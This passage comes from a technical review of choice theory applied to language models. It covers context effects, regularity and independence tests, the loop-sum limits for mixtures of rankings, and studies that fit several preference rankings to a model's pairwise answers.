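The other five rankings have matching formulas, and the six probabilities always add up to 1, so a mixture exists as long as none of them is negative. In the example, the ranking safety, loyalty, honesty would need a probability of 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) makes the same point with an option whose share rises from 50% to 60%, which a mixture of consistent choosers could reproduce only if one of them had a weight of −10%. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* notes that mixtures of Luce models also satisfy regularity, so they can't reproduce either example.

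A breach does not prove that the language model lacks a stable order. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two noisy choosers. The first always prefers y to x, but picks x 20% of the time in the pair and 30% in the triple. The second always prefers x to y, and picks x 70% of the time in the pair and 80% in the triple. On average, they pick x 45% of the time in the pair and 55% in the triple, so y leads in the pair and x leads in the triple.

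Neither chooser changed its order, so the averaging created the reversal. Each chooser did breach regularity, because x gained ten points with both. An average of choosers who all satisfy regularity also satisfies it. A researcher who pools several wordings should therefore look for reversals within each wording, but can take a regularity breach in the pooled results as a sign that at least one wording breaches it too.

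Position effects can also produce a breach. Suppose loyalty wins 5% of its pairwise questions against honesty, and position has no effect on those answers. If position decides 30% of the answers once the list has three options, loyalty gets a third of those, and its share can rise to 13.5% without any change in how the language model values it. Answers decided by position pull every share towards one-third, so they can't raise a share above that. A rise to well above one-third, such as loyalty's rise to 45%, must have another cause.

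### Detecting small shifts among many values

The balanced design for nine values described earlier gives 80 answers for each pair and 120 for each triple. With evenly matched options, the standard error of a log-odds shift is then about 0.32. The shift in a single comparison reaches two standard errors only if the third option nearly doubles or halves the odds between the other two.

A second problem with running all 84 triples is the number of tests. Each triple contains three pairs, which makes 252 log-odds shifts to test, and about 13 will pass a 5% test by chance. With a simple correction for 252 tests, a result needs a z-score beyond about 3.7, so the shift of −2.2 would not count. The tests also share data. All seven triples that contain honesty and loyalty use the same pairwise answers, so one unlucky sample of those answers can produce seven apparent shifts. The best way to confirm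 a particular shift is to collect fresh answers to both the pair and the triple.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

The direction of a shift can suggest its cause. Research on people has named three context effects, which are easiest to see when the options differ in two ways. Suppose action A prevents eight injuries and breaks four promises, while action B prevents five injuries and breaks one promise. The table shows how people tend to respond when different third actions are added.

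| Third action | Relation to A and B | Typical effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents 9 injuries, breaks 5 promises | Much like A, a little better on one count and a little worse on the other | Similarity effect: A loses more than B |
| Prevents 7 injuries, breaks 5 promises | Worse than A on both counts, but better than B on one | Attraction effect: A gains on B |
| Prevents 12 injuries, breaks 8 promises | Makes A the middle option | Compromise effect: A gains on B |

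The first two rows differ by only two injuries, yet they push A in opposite directions.

The *similarity effect* goes back to an objection that the economist Gerard Debreu raised to Luce's theory in 1960. Transport researchers retell the objection with a red bus and a blue bus. Tversky developed elimination by aspects to try to explain the effect. Mixtures of rankings can produce it, so it violates independence but not regularity.

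Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the *attraction effect* in 1982. The *decoy* is the inferior third option, and the *target* is the option that beats it on every count. In the classic result, adding the decoy raises the target's share of all choices, which breaks regularity. Itamar Simonson described the *compromise effect* in 1989. It can raise the middle option's share or only shift its odds.

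Some of these effects are harder to find in people than others. Devine, Goulding and colleagues report in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that two teams trying to replicate the attraction effect found it only when the options were described by numbers. Devine and colleagues then looked for it in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They inferred each shopper's options from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day, and compared popular pairs in which one wine was cheaper and the other better rated. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on offer, preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%.

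An abstract value such as honesty has no price or rating, so no word on a list of values is clearly worse than honesty in every respect. Testing values for attraction or compromise effects therefore requires descriptions of actions, like those in the table. A similarity effect can still appear with a list of words.

### A pre-registered test of a decision model

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made the most detailed measurement of the effect of adding a third option. They tested Jev, a hosted classifier that returns a probability for each option on a supplied list. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before the first measurement, and made 299,463 calls to the model.

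Each question gave Jev a short text, such as a message to a bank, and asked which label described it. The two main options were the correct label and the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a separate run. The researchers then added one of five third options. They measured shifts on the 647 of 2,500 texts for which both main labels had received at least 5% in the separate run, so the results apply to fairly close choices. They shuffled all the calls together, and repeating the two-option questions at the end showed that the model had not drifted.

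Jev's probabilities vary a little between identical calls, so two measurements will differ even if the third option has no influence. This makes the size of a shift hard to estimate. Averaging the signed shifts removes the noise but also cancels real shifts in opposite directions, while averaging their absolute values keeps the real shifts but counts noise as an effect.

Rajput and colleagues solved this by measuring every choice set twice. For each text, they calculated a *squared excess*:

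squared excess = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

Here ΔL is the measured shift in log-odds, n₂ is the difference between the two measurements of the pair, and n₃ is the difference between the two measurements of the triple. On average, ΔL² equals the true squared shift plus the noise variances of the pair and the triple. The difference between two measurements of the same choice set has twice the noise variance of one measurement, so n₂²/2 and n₃²/2 estimate these two variances. Subtracting both from ΔL² gives an estimate of the true squared shift.

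For example, if the measured shift is 0.30 and the repeats differ by 0.10 and 0.14, the squared excess is 0.090 − 0.015 = 0.075. A single text can give a negative value by chance, so the researchers averaged over texts before taking the square root. The result is a typical size for the shift in *nats*, the units of natural-log odds.

A researcher who samples answers from a chatbot can make a similar correction by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared estimate. In the honesty example, 0.66² − 0.30² is about 0.35. Averaging these figures over many pairs can reveal a general sensitivity to third options even when no single comparison is significant.

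Every kind of third option shifted Jev's odds of choosing one of the original two options over the other by more than noise could explain. The table gives the results when the third option was listed last, for the two main collections, one of banking messages and one of more general requests.

| Third option | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average shift towards the correct label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
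| Label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same collection | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

A shift of 0.20 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 by 1.7. Typical run-to-run noise for the same comparisons was 0.15–0.17. The unrelated label affected the odds even though it received at most 0.1% of the probability, so an option the model almost never picks can still change the choice between two others. The effect on decisions was smaller. Across all the banking messages, adding a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice 15% of the time, and adding any other third option changed it 5–6% of the time. Repeating an identical call changed it 1% of the time.

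A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, as the similarity effect predicts. Rajput and colleagues conclude that there was no attraction effect, but their experiment did not fully test for one, because a similar label isn't necessarily worse than the original in every respect. They leave testing decoys that are worse in every respect to future work, along with a test of regularity.

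### One option under two names

Luce's model and elimination by aspects predict very different results when the third option is a paraphrase of one of the other two, as the earlier example of honesty and truthfulness showed. Rajput and colleagues compared both predictions with Jev's average probabilities on 547 texts.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
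| Pair | 66% | 34% | Not offered |
| Triple, Luce prediction | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Triple, elimination by aspects prediction | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Triple, Jev's result | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept almost all its probability, so Jev treated the paraphrase as adding nothing. But the paraphrase got only a third of the wrong label's former share, rather than half. This suggests that adding truthfulness to a list of values might lower honesty's share while leaving loyalty's almost unchanged. Honesty would then drop in the ordering only because it appeared under two names.

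### Longer lists and separate questions

Extra options had more influence with every doubling of the list. With labels from unrelated subjects as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 nats with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. When unrelated labels were added only after related ones ran out, the typical shift with 255 options was 0.80. Rajput and colleagues kept the text and the two main labels the same while they lengthened the list, so the growth can't come from different questions, as it might in the comparison by Song and colleagues. Because the effect grows with the list, comparing pairs with triples should show smaller effects than comparing pairs with a full list of nine values.

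By contrast, adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. This result depends on how Jev handles its questions, so it doesn't justify putting several value comparisons into one conversation with a chatbot.

Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes/no question about each label. The odds between the two main labels then stayed almost fixed, with shifts below 0.02 nats. But picking the label with the highest probability of "yes" gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 labels the gap was nearly 16 points, and ties explained little of it.

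### From classification to values

If adding a third option to a classification task changes the odds between the first two, that is an error. Each text has one correct label, and the odds that a message is about a lost card rather than a stolen one should not depend on whether the list also includes exchange rates. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a test suite for models like Jev, treats this independence as a law for that reason, but as only an assumption when the probabilities represent preferences. A language model that weighs honesty against loyalty differently when safety is also an option may not be making a mistake. The shift still matters to the researcher, because the model's pairwise odds will then give wrong predictions for choices among three options.

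The yes/no result applies only partly to values, because they have no answer key against which to measure a loss of accuracy. Still, it is a reason to be wary of rating each value separately. Separate ratings prevent other options from influencing the rating, but they may be worse at telling close options apart.

The sizes of the shifts probably don't carry over to other models, because they depend on how a model reads its options. Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two small models. One, Kev-4B, scores each option separately, and its shifts were only 0.01–0.03 nats. The other, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, had all the options in its prompt, as a chatbot does, and its shifts were 0.70–1.10 nats, larger than Jev's. But the Qwen model chose the correct one of the two labels only 55% of the time, so it had little preference between them, and a better model might shift less.

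JevBench also shows why a test of independence needs other evidence. Feng scored 21 openly released models on 50 rules of consistency. Three of the rules require the relative shares of the remaining options to stay the same when the tester adds an off-topic option, removes each option in turn, or asks about each pair alone. The models' overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9, while a dummy model that ignored the text and gave every answer equal probability scored 89.4. A language model that chooses among values at random will also satisfy independence perfectly.

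Feng counts a test as passed if the shares differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The honesty example fails because honesty's share of the answers choosing honesty or loyalty fell from 60% to 44%. This tolerance suits models that return the same probabilities every time. With 100 sampled answers per choice set, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the test would often fail even if the preference hadn't changed.

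### Workplace decisions by GPT-4o-mini

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, from the choice-analysis software package PrefGraph, studies choices closer to those a chatbot makes. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, made decisions in five kinds of office work: customer support, alert triage, content moderation, job screening and procurement. Each kind had five possible actions and ten cases. For every case, the model chose from each of the ten pairs of actions and from five of the ten possible triples, under five system prompts.

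At temperature zero, in 37 instances the action that won a triple had lost to one of the other two in a pair. Job screening accounted for 15 of them, content moderation for nine, procurement for eight, customer support for three and alert triage for two.

PrefGraph gives no rate for these reversals, and it is inconsistent about how many combinations of case and prompt it analysed. Fifty cases and five prompts make 250 combinations, but only 150 had enough data, according to the section on computing costs. The larger figure fits the rest of the results better. The study made 3,750 calls at temperature zero, which is 15 for each of 250 combinations, and the pass rates for each prompt come in steps of ten percentage points, as they should with ten cases each. The rate is about three reversals per 100 triples if there were 250 combinations, which give 1,250 triples, and about five per 100 if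 there were 150.

A combination failed PrefGraph's consistency test if its choices formed any cycle, with the winner of a triple counted as preferred to both other options. Judging from the pass rates, 40 of the 250 combinations failed. Every reversal causes a failure, but customer support and alert triage together had ten failures and only five reversals, so at least five of those failures came from longer cycles.

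In job screening, many reversals looked like a compromise effect. For an applicant with five years of relevant experience but no computer science degree, GPT-4o-mini chose to arrange a phone interview when the only alternative was putting the application on hold. When automatic rejection was also available, it chose the hold, which was now the middle option. In content moderation, adding a lenient action tended to make the model stricter, and adding an extreme one made it more moderate.

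The order of the actions could explain some of this. PrefGraph called the model only once per choice set, so it did not balance that order. If the actions appeared in the order PrefGraph lists them, adding rejection moved "hold" from first place to the middle. Repeating the job-screening cases in all six orders would show whether the model favours the moderate action or whichever action is in the middle of the list.

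PrefGraph also collected 20 answers to each choice set at temperature 0.7 and tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain the shares. Fewer combinations passed, and the rate in customer support fell from 88% to 54%. PrefGraph describes the inconsistency as structural, because only 8–12% of choice sets produced mixed answers. Where answers are mixed, however, a test of regularity based on 20 answers needs an allowance for noise, and PrefGraph doesn't describe one. If a model chooses evenly between two options and never picks the third, adding the third will appear to raise a given option's share about 44% of the time by chance.

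### Swapping the third option

If a model's choice between two options shifts when a third is added, the cause might be the longer list and not the particular option added. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by comparing two triples. Two Llama 3 models judged chatbot answers in a set A, B and C, then in a set A, B and D. The researchers kept A and B in the same order and counted how often each judge's preference between them reversed.

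| Judge | Reversals with the swapped answer last | Reversals with the swapped answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The third option affected the larger model less, and it affected both models more when it came before the other two. Rajput and colleagues saw the same pattern in Jev, where a paraphrase shifted the odds by an average of 0.57 nats when it came first and 0.36 when it came last. A language model processes its prompt in order, so a third option at the start can affect how it processes everything that follows.

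These percentages are hard to interpret because Tripathi and colleagues do not report repeating identical triples as a baseline. Some reversals may be near-ties that would have changed anyway. They also tested only one order of A and B. A study of values could use the same design by asking about honesty, loyalty and safety, then replacing safety with fairness, and repeating each triple in all six orders. Comparing how often honesty and loyalty switch places between the two triples with how often they switch between two runs of the same triple would isolate the influence of the third value.

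### Decoys in hiring and shopping

The clearest breach of regularity in a language model comes from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, an early study of the attraction effect. The study asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two candidates for a job with two equally important requirements. The target had three years of experience in the first and six in the second, and the competitor had the reverse. The decoy, a third candidate, had two years in the first and five in the second, so it was worse than the target on both.

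Adding the decoy raised the target's share of all choices for all six occupations in GPT-3.5 and for five in GPT-4. GPT-4 gave 600 answers for each triple, spread over all six orders of the options, and the increases were statistically significant. A warning about decoys in the prompt did not remove the effect. No mixture of rankings can explain these two models' choices on these questions. OpenAI has since replaced both models many times, so the result is better evidence that language models can behave this way than that current ones do.

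More recent work on decoys gives mixed results. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch in which decoys influenced what AI agents bought when they shopped through a graphical interface. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated drivers almost never took an inferior road, but its presence moved traffic towards the road that was better than it in every respect.

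In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in a language model. They compared 501 people with their "digital twins", each a copy of the model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Every person and every twin made three choices between printers, televisions or phone plans: one from a pair, one from a triple with a decoy and one from a triple designed to make one option a compromise. The decoy made people, but not the twins, significantly more likely to choose the target. The compromise triple had no significant effect on people overall, and made the twins significantly less likely to choose the middle option.

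Two features of the design limit what the twins' results show. The twins chose the target far more often than people did overall, which left little room for a decoy to raise its share. The analysis also used only whether the chooser picked the target, so the twins' drop in the compromise triple could mean just that the third product took some of the target's share. Even the Luce model predicts such a drop. Comparing the odds of choosing one original product over the other would show whether their relative appeal had changed.

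In an early study of a related problem, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had models rank four possible answers to exam questions and then rank only three of them. When they removed a wrong answer, GPT-4o's two rankings had a similarity of about 80 on a scale where 100 means no change, and Llama 3 70B's about 66. Changing only the labels, for example from letters to Roman numerals, gave similarities of about 92 and 87. Removing an answer seemed to disturb the rankings more than relabelling did, though the two comparisons involved lists of different lengths. Similarity fell much further when they removed the correct answer, but the correct answer is not an irrelevant alternative.

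### Moral choices by newer models

None of these experiments used values, and most used models that are now old. Newer models may still have the problem. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context, and that reasoning before answering made two of four Qwen 3 models more sensitive. In that paper, "context" means wording that presents a purchase as either a pleasure or a practical need, so the finding is only indirect evidence about third options.

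In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the moral choices of 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 307 dilemmas with two possible actions, then added two more: a compromise between the original actions, and an alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the values that the chosen actions expressed.

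On average, the models chose one of the two added actions 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, although the two groups of actions belonged to different dilemmas. People chose the added actions about 60% of the time in both groups.

The values behind the chosen actions changed as well. In dilemmas based on film plots, wisdom's share of the values that Claude Opus 4.5 expressed rose by 8.4 percentage points, while freedom's fell by 7.5. GPT-5's shares changed by similar amounts. A researcher who ranked a model's values from its choices could therefore get different orderings from the two-option and four-option versions of the same dilemmas.

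This doesn't show that the added actions changed how the models compared the original two. Suppose a model is evenly split between the original actions, and a compromise is as attractive as both of them together. By Luce's rule, the model chooses the compromise half the time and each original action a quarter of the time. The totals now include whatever values the compromise expresses, but the odds between the original actions are still even.

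To test independence with these dilemmas, a researcher would compare the odds between the two original actions before and after adding the others. This has to be done separately for each dilemma, because the added actions are chosen much more often in some dilemmas than in others, so pooling the remaining answers would change the mix of dilemmas being compared. The test also needs repeated answers to each dilemma, with the original actions still chosen fairly often. Choi and colleagues put each dilemma to a model in five wordings and kept the majority choice, which is enough to identify the favourite but not to measure its odds. Adding one alternative at a time, sometimes an unattractive action and sometimes a good compromise, would show whether the added action merely takes answers from the original two or changes how the model evaluates them.

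## Testing whether one model holds several rankings

A language model may have several rankings, each free of cycles, and follow a different one from answer to answer. Its pairwise choices can then form a cycle without its preferences being incoherent. Pairs and triples can also give different orderings without either being wrong, because they summarise the same set of rankings in different ways. The size of the win rates determines whether a mixture of rankings can explain a particular cycle.

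### How coherent rankings produce a cycle

Suppose a model follows each of these three rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking | Honesty beats safety? | Safety beats loyalty? | Loyalty beats honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, safety, loyalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety, loyalty, honesty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loyalty, honesty, safety | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of the three rankings put honesty above safety, two put safety above loyalty, and two put loyalty above honesty, so the first value in each of these pairs wins two-thirds of the time. Collecting more answers won't remove this cycle, because the true rates form it. When the model picks only the best of all three, each value wins a third of the time, so the result is a tie instead of a cycle.

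Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 as a problem with majority voting. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. They think it may apply to language models because developers train them on text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then on feedback from many raters.

### The limit around a loop

No ranking can give three "yes" answers in the table, because that ranking would itself be a cycle. Nor can it give none, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore gives one or two, and so does the average over any mixture:

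1 ≤ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

This is the mixture rule from the study of gambles, rewritten as a sum around a loop. In Condorcet's example, the sum equals the upper limit. If each option beats the next 80% of the time, the sum is 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. A model that gives the same cyclic answers every time has a sum of 3.

Choices can also exceed the limit without forming a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 60%, the order is clearly A, B, C, but the loop sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2.

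Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) note in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that for up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits the pairwise rates whenever every loop of three stays within the limits. With six or more options, the rates must meet further conditions, so nine values could pass on all 84 triples and still not fit any mixture.

The limit separates unstable preferences from incoherent ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes patients whose choices varied between occasions but still fit a mixture of rankings.

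A loop sum above 2 needs another explanation. The options themselves may determine which ranking the model follows. For example, a choice between honesty and safety might suggest professional advice, while a choice between loyalty and honesty might suggest friendship. Every answer could then follow a coherent ranking, but the probability of using each ranking would vary from pair to pair, and a mixture requires it to stay the same.

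Another explanation is a rule of thumb that Tversky observed in people choosing between gambles. They took the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, but went by the chance of winning when the difference was large. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 open-weight models for this pattern, using five sets of five gambles in six formats. About 330 of the 6,000 triples formed a cycle. Of these, 222 ran in the direction Tversky's rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction.

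### Passing the test by answering at random

A loop sum estimated from sampled answers needs a margin of error. If all three rates are 0.8 and each comes from 40 answers, the standard error of the sum is about 0.11, so a sum of 2.4 is well above the limit of 2. If the rates are 0.7, the sum is only 2.1, and confirming that it exceeds the limit takes about 250 answers per pair.

Position effects make the test easier to pass. If position decides a fraction q of the answers and the researcher averages over both orders, a perfect cycle's loop sum falls from 3 to 3 − 1.5q. When q is at least two-thirds, the sum is within the limit of 2, so even a perfect cycle passes.

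Temperature has a similar effect. Suppose each option in a cycle beats the next 80% of the time at temperature 1, so the odds are 4 to 1. If the logits stay the same, doubling the temperature reduces the odds to 2 to 1. Each option then beats the next two-thirds of the time, and the sum falls from 2.4, which fails the test, to 2, which passes.

Song and colleagues saw this effect in their data. Each model had 30 sets of results, one for each combination of gambles and format. On average, 25.2 sets satisfied the mixture rule at temperature 0.2 and 28.1 did at temperature 2.0. They attribute the increase to choice probabilities moving towards one half, not to more coherent preferences. Gemma 3 27B was an exception. It passed only five or six sets at any temperature, so a mixture of rankings is a poor explanation for most of its choices.

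Their test also penalised very decisive models. It used exact first-token probabilities and allowed no tolerance, so a model that chose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 97% would fail with a loop sum of 2.01, just above the limit of 2. This may partly explain why models tuned to follow instructions passed less often than untuned ones, averaging 24.9 out of 30 compared with 28.5. A report should therefore give the largest excess over the limit as well as the number of failures.

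### Testing seven models for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find several rankings in one language model. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each:

- choosing the funnier of two jokes
- choosing which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about such dilemmas
- choosing the US city with the larger population
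- choosing the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

The researchers first tested whether a single list of strengths could explain each model's answers, using strong stochastic transitivity, the rule about margins. They ordered the items by win rate and measured, for every triple, how far the first item's win rate against the last fell below what the rule requires. They then averaged these shortfalls, counting zero for triples that met the rule.

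To find how large the shortfall would be from noise alone, they fitted a curve that predicts each pair's result from the gap between the two items' overall win rates. The curve could take any shape as long as a larger gap never predicted a lower rate. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared the average shortfall in each set with the observed average.

The observed shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

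The excess also remained when the researchers analysed each wording and presentation order separately, so pooling them did not cause it. Its size varied widely, with a median across these analyses of 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but only 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

The paper concludes that no random utility model with a single ordering can explain the results, but it uses "random utility" narrowly, to mean a fixed score for each item plus independent noise from one common distribution. Hess and colleagues describe the term's original, wider meaning, in which the noise can follow any distribution and the chooser's whole ranking may vary from one choice to the next. A mixture of rankings is a random utility model in that wider sense.

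The difference matters because a Thurstone model with unequal spreads, the kind that Mazeika and colleagues fit, can also break the strong rule, so the test does not rule out their approach. The simulation is also approximate because it uses gaps in win rate in place of gaps in strength. The paper's derivation justifies this only when the items' strengths are fairly close.

### Fitting several rankings to the answers

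Chawla and colleagues then fitted a *mixture Bradley–Terry model*. It has several components, each with its own list of strengths, and one component produces each answer. The probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Σₖ wₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) vₖ(A) / (vₖ(A) + vₖ(B))]

Here wₖ is the weight of component k, vₖ(A) is A's strength in that component, and αₖ is the fraction of the component's answers that are coin flips. Suppose honesty is four times as strong as loyalty in a component with weight 0.7, and the ratio is reversed in a second component with weight 0.3. If 10% of answers are coin flips in both, honesty wins 77% of the time under the first and 23% under the second, for a weighted average of 61%.

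A component's answers vary, unlike those of a single ranking. But a Bradley–Terry model and a coin flip are both mixtures of rankings, so the loop limit still applies to the fitted model as a whole. It can't produce a loop sum above 2, however many components it has.

The researchers allowed up to five components and summarised the fitted weights as an *effective number* of components:

effective number = exp(−Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ)

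Two components with equal weights give a value of 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. In the table of results, an asterisk marks cases where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

| Language model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
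| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Eight of the 28 fits found only one component, yet most of those models had failed the test for a single list of strengths. OLMo 3, with one component on half-lives, had a median excess shortfall of 7.7 percentage points, and Gemma 4, with one on the Moral Machine, had an excess of 3.3 points. A single Bradley–Terry component can't produce violations of the strong rule, even with coin flips added, so several rankings do not explain those violations.

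The highest counts are also uncertain. A value of 4.9 is close to the maximum of five, and the fitting procedure was less reliable with five components in tests on simulated data. It was also less reliable when coin flips dominated the answers or when many components had similar strengths. The simulated data came from the same mixture model, so these tests assume that the model is correct and measure only how well the procedure fits it.

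Question wording may also account for some components. The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. The model might rank jokes differently in that role. Fitting the mixture to each wording's answers separately would show whether the extra components remain.

### Predicting pairs the model has not seen

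More components always allow a closer fit, so the researchers also tested the mixture's predictions. They divided the pairs into five groups. For each group, they hid every answer about its pairs, fitted the mixture to the remaining answers and predicted the hidden win rates.

The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models having close to one component on the latter two tasks, but by their own count, four of the seven models had more than two effective components on city populations. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee that the mixture will predict better.

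The comparison also left out a Thurstone model with unequal spreads, which might have predicted some of the same pairs with only one ordering. The researchers acknowledge that if the noise in two options tends to rise and fall together, as it might for near-duplicates, their method can't distinguish this from several rankings.

Triples would provide a harder test. The mixture fitted to pairs also predicts how often each option wins a triple. In the formula, αₖ/3 replaces αₖ/2, and A's strength is divided by the total strength of all three options. A researcher with a matched experiment could compare these predictions with the actual triples, but Chawla and colleagues collected only pairs.

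### Different values or confusion

The researchers fitted the same mixture to human answers on the Moral Machine and found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favored protecting law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The third had the remaining 15%.

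Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68) but was unrelated to the third human component. Gemma 3's two main components matched neither of the human patterns the researchers named. The two models' overall rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06), even though the same company developed both.

Human components could reflect different groups of people, since many people contributed answers. That explanation doesn't apply to a single language model, and the results on factual questions suggest that its components may reflect errors rather than several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver as the third-largest US city in two components and as 41st in the largest component. Denver is actually 19th, and its population doesn't depend on anyone's values. The researchers describe this as structured confusion about particular items.

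The same could happen with values. If one component ranks loyalty first and another ranks it seventh, the model may have two views of loyalty, or it may read the word in two ways. Chawla and colleagues note that no evidence beyond the model's choices yet confirms their components. They suggest looking for matching themes in the model's written reasoning or matching patterns in its internal activity.

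Some pairs of models, such as Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS, had similar overall rankings on the Moral Machine even though some of their components disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had dissimilar overall rankings but some similar components.

The second pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models with five components each have 25 pairs to compare. Even if all the rankings of 50 items were unrelated, the most similar pair would have a rank correlation of about 0.28 by chance. Claiming that two models share a component should therefore require a much higher correlation, or components that reappear in new answers.

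### Why pairs may not identify the rankings

Even perfect knowledge of every pairwise rate may not reveal which rankings produced it. Compare a model that follows A-B-C half the time and C-B-A the other half with one that follows all six possible rankings equally often. Both split evenly on every pair, but their triples differ:

| Mixture | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A-B-C, half C-B-A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
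| All six rankings equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With three options, also asking the model to pick the best of all three solves the problem. If some mixture of rankings fits the answers, the earlier formula then gives the probability of each of the six rankings.

With four options, pairs and best-only triples no longer determine the probability of each ranking. There are 24 rankings, and because their probabilities must add up to 1, 23 of them are unknown. All the pairs and best-only triples together provide only 14 independent figures. Nine values have 362,880 possible rankings, so a researcher with a longer list has to assume some structure, such as a mixture of a few Bradley–Terry components.

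Under that assumption, pairwise comparisons can be enough to identify the mixture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise rates determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry components for almost all possible strengths and weights if there are at least five options. If the data instead record only the top choice from each set of three, four options are enough.

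Counting the unknowns helps explain these numbers. Two components with n options have 2(n − 1) relative strengths and one weight to estimate. Four options therefore give seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five give nine unknowns and ten pairs. Four options also form four triples, which provide eight independent shares for estimating the seven unknowns.

"Almost all" allows some exceptions, including two components with equal weights and exactly opposite preferences. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows every rate exactly, but in practice the rates have to be estimated from the model's answers. If the components are nearly opposite, this could take an impractical number of answers. Zhang and colleagues proved nothing for three or more components, so their result doesn't cover the five-component mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

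An even split can also come from indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences in preference, indifference that the forced choice hides, or both. A researcher can investigate this by repeating close pairs and allowing "equal preference" as an answer. Frequent neutral answers would suggest indifference, while frequent decisive answers in both directions would suggest competing rankings.

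### The theorem on choices among three

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) studied the same problem for the human feedback that developers use to train language models. They considered a very large number of people who each make a single choice between responses. Each response has measured features, such as relevance and style, and people weight these features differently. They asked whether one can infer from the choices how the weights vary across the population.

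They showed that comparing options in pairs is not always enough to detect several rankings. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, every pair splits evenly, whatever the weights are. The data then look the same whether people have strong opposing preferences or none.

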